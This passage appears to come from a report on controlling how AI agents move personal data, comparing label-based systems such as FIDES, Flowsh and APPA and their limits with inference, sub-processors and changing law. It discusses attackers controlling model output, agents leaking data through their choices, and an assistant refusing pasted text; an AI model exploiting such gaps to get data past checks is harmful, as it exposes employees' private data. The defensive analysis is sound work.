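Pasted text usually has no label. When the manager copies grievances from a document into a chat window, the clipboard does not record which office they came from. Flowsh gives unlabeled files a configurable default label, such as "untrusted and readable only by the user". An assistant could treat pasted text the same way and refuse to send it until she had identified its source. That would be safe, but she might switch to a private account with no checks.

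Nobody can reliably tell which input to a model led to which sentence in its answer, so Costa and colleagues give each answer the labels of everything the model received. Paraphrasing does not remove these labels. However, the method over-labels, because a harmless sentence about meeting rooms inherits the restrictions on a doctor's letter if the model received both. Flowsh also over-labels, because it treats opening a file as reading all of it and gives one label to everything a command produces.

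Inference is harder to handle. A model might infer from someone's absences and changed shifts that she is pregnant. Her calendar and the rota may have permissive labels because neither contains health data, and the conclusion would inherit those labels. Facts that a model learned in training have no labels.

Many outside services cannot receive or return labels. An agent can partly address this by giving a transcript the same labels as the recording it sent to a transcription company. *APPA* lets data from an unlabelled tool pass through intermediate steps while noting that its source is unknown. Neither method controls what the transcription company does with its own copy.

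A label may also be wrong about the destination. For example, it may permit sending data to a provider in Ireland that forwards some requests to a sub-processor in another country at busy times. The agent's software has only the provider's address, so it lets the data through. Flowsh identifies destinations by web address, which doesn't reliably show who operates the server or where it is. The employer would have to keep an up-to-date list of recipients and their sub-processors, based on what providers disclose.

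The legal grounds for a transfer also depend on its purpose. The Seoul office might need consent to send a salary to a chatbot but not to a payroll company in the same country. A label could include permitted purposes, but someone would then have to determine the purpose of each request. *SPA* points out that rules of this kind can express more than simple labels, but their guarantees depend on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

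The law can change after a file is labelled. If the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework, every label that listed the United States as a permitted destination because of it would be out of date. A better label would record the legal ground for the transfer, so that software could check that the ground was still valid before each transfer.

### Checks at the tool boundary

Developers can track data without seeing inside the model, because every outgoing call goes through the program around it. They can do this if that program labels everything the model receives, applies all those labels to everything the model produces, and checks them before each outgoing call. *APPA*, for instance, assumes that the model may propose any tool call, whether because of an attack or a mistake.

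This reply holds for text that an agent sends directly, if the labels are right and every route out passes through a check. Flowsh shows that software can close most other routes, because the commands it runs can reach the network only through a monitored channel. In its tests without approvals, none of the 40 attacks succeeded, even though the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output.

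It holds less well for what an agent reveals through its choices. If the agent contacts an occupational health service only when an email mentions an illness, the service could infer the illness from a request that quotes nothing from the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such leaks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that they can be efficient where text serves as both data and instructions. For the manager's meeting, though, the emails the agent sends openly are a much bigger problem.

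The most serious gap is the call to the model itself. FIDES, as tested, checks labels before tool calls but treats sending text to the model as harmless. That is reasonable against an attacker who cannot see the model's traffic, but under transfer rules the company that runs the model may be the importer of the data. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) notes that lists of agent-security risks usually treat the model as a fixed computing resource and omit the legal consequences of its location. In the financial system it describes, replacing a rules engine with an agent added a document store and a model endpoint, and customer data could cross a border at either.

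Costa and colleagues note that a designer can move the check so that it also covers requests to the model. The Madrid office could then stop the doctor's letter before it reached a US provider. It could also run a model on its own server, which would remove that transfer and leave only the tools to check. If the list of approved services were short and staff kept the labels up to date, checks at the boundary could prevent most unapproved direct transfers.

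They would do much less if the provider ran the whole agent, because the employer would control only the data passing between its own systems and the provider. It would depend on the provider to check every later step and share the record.
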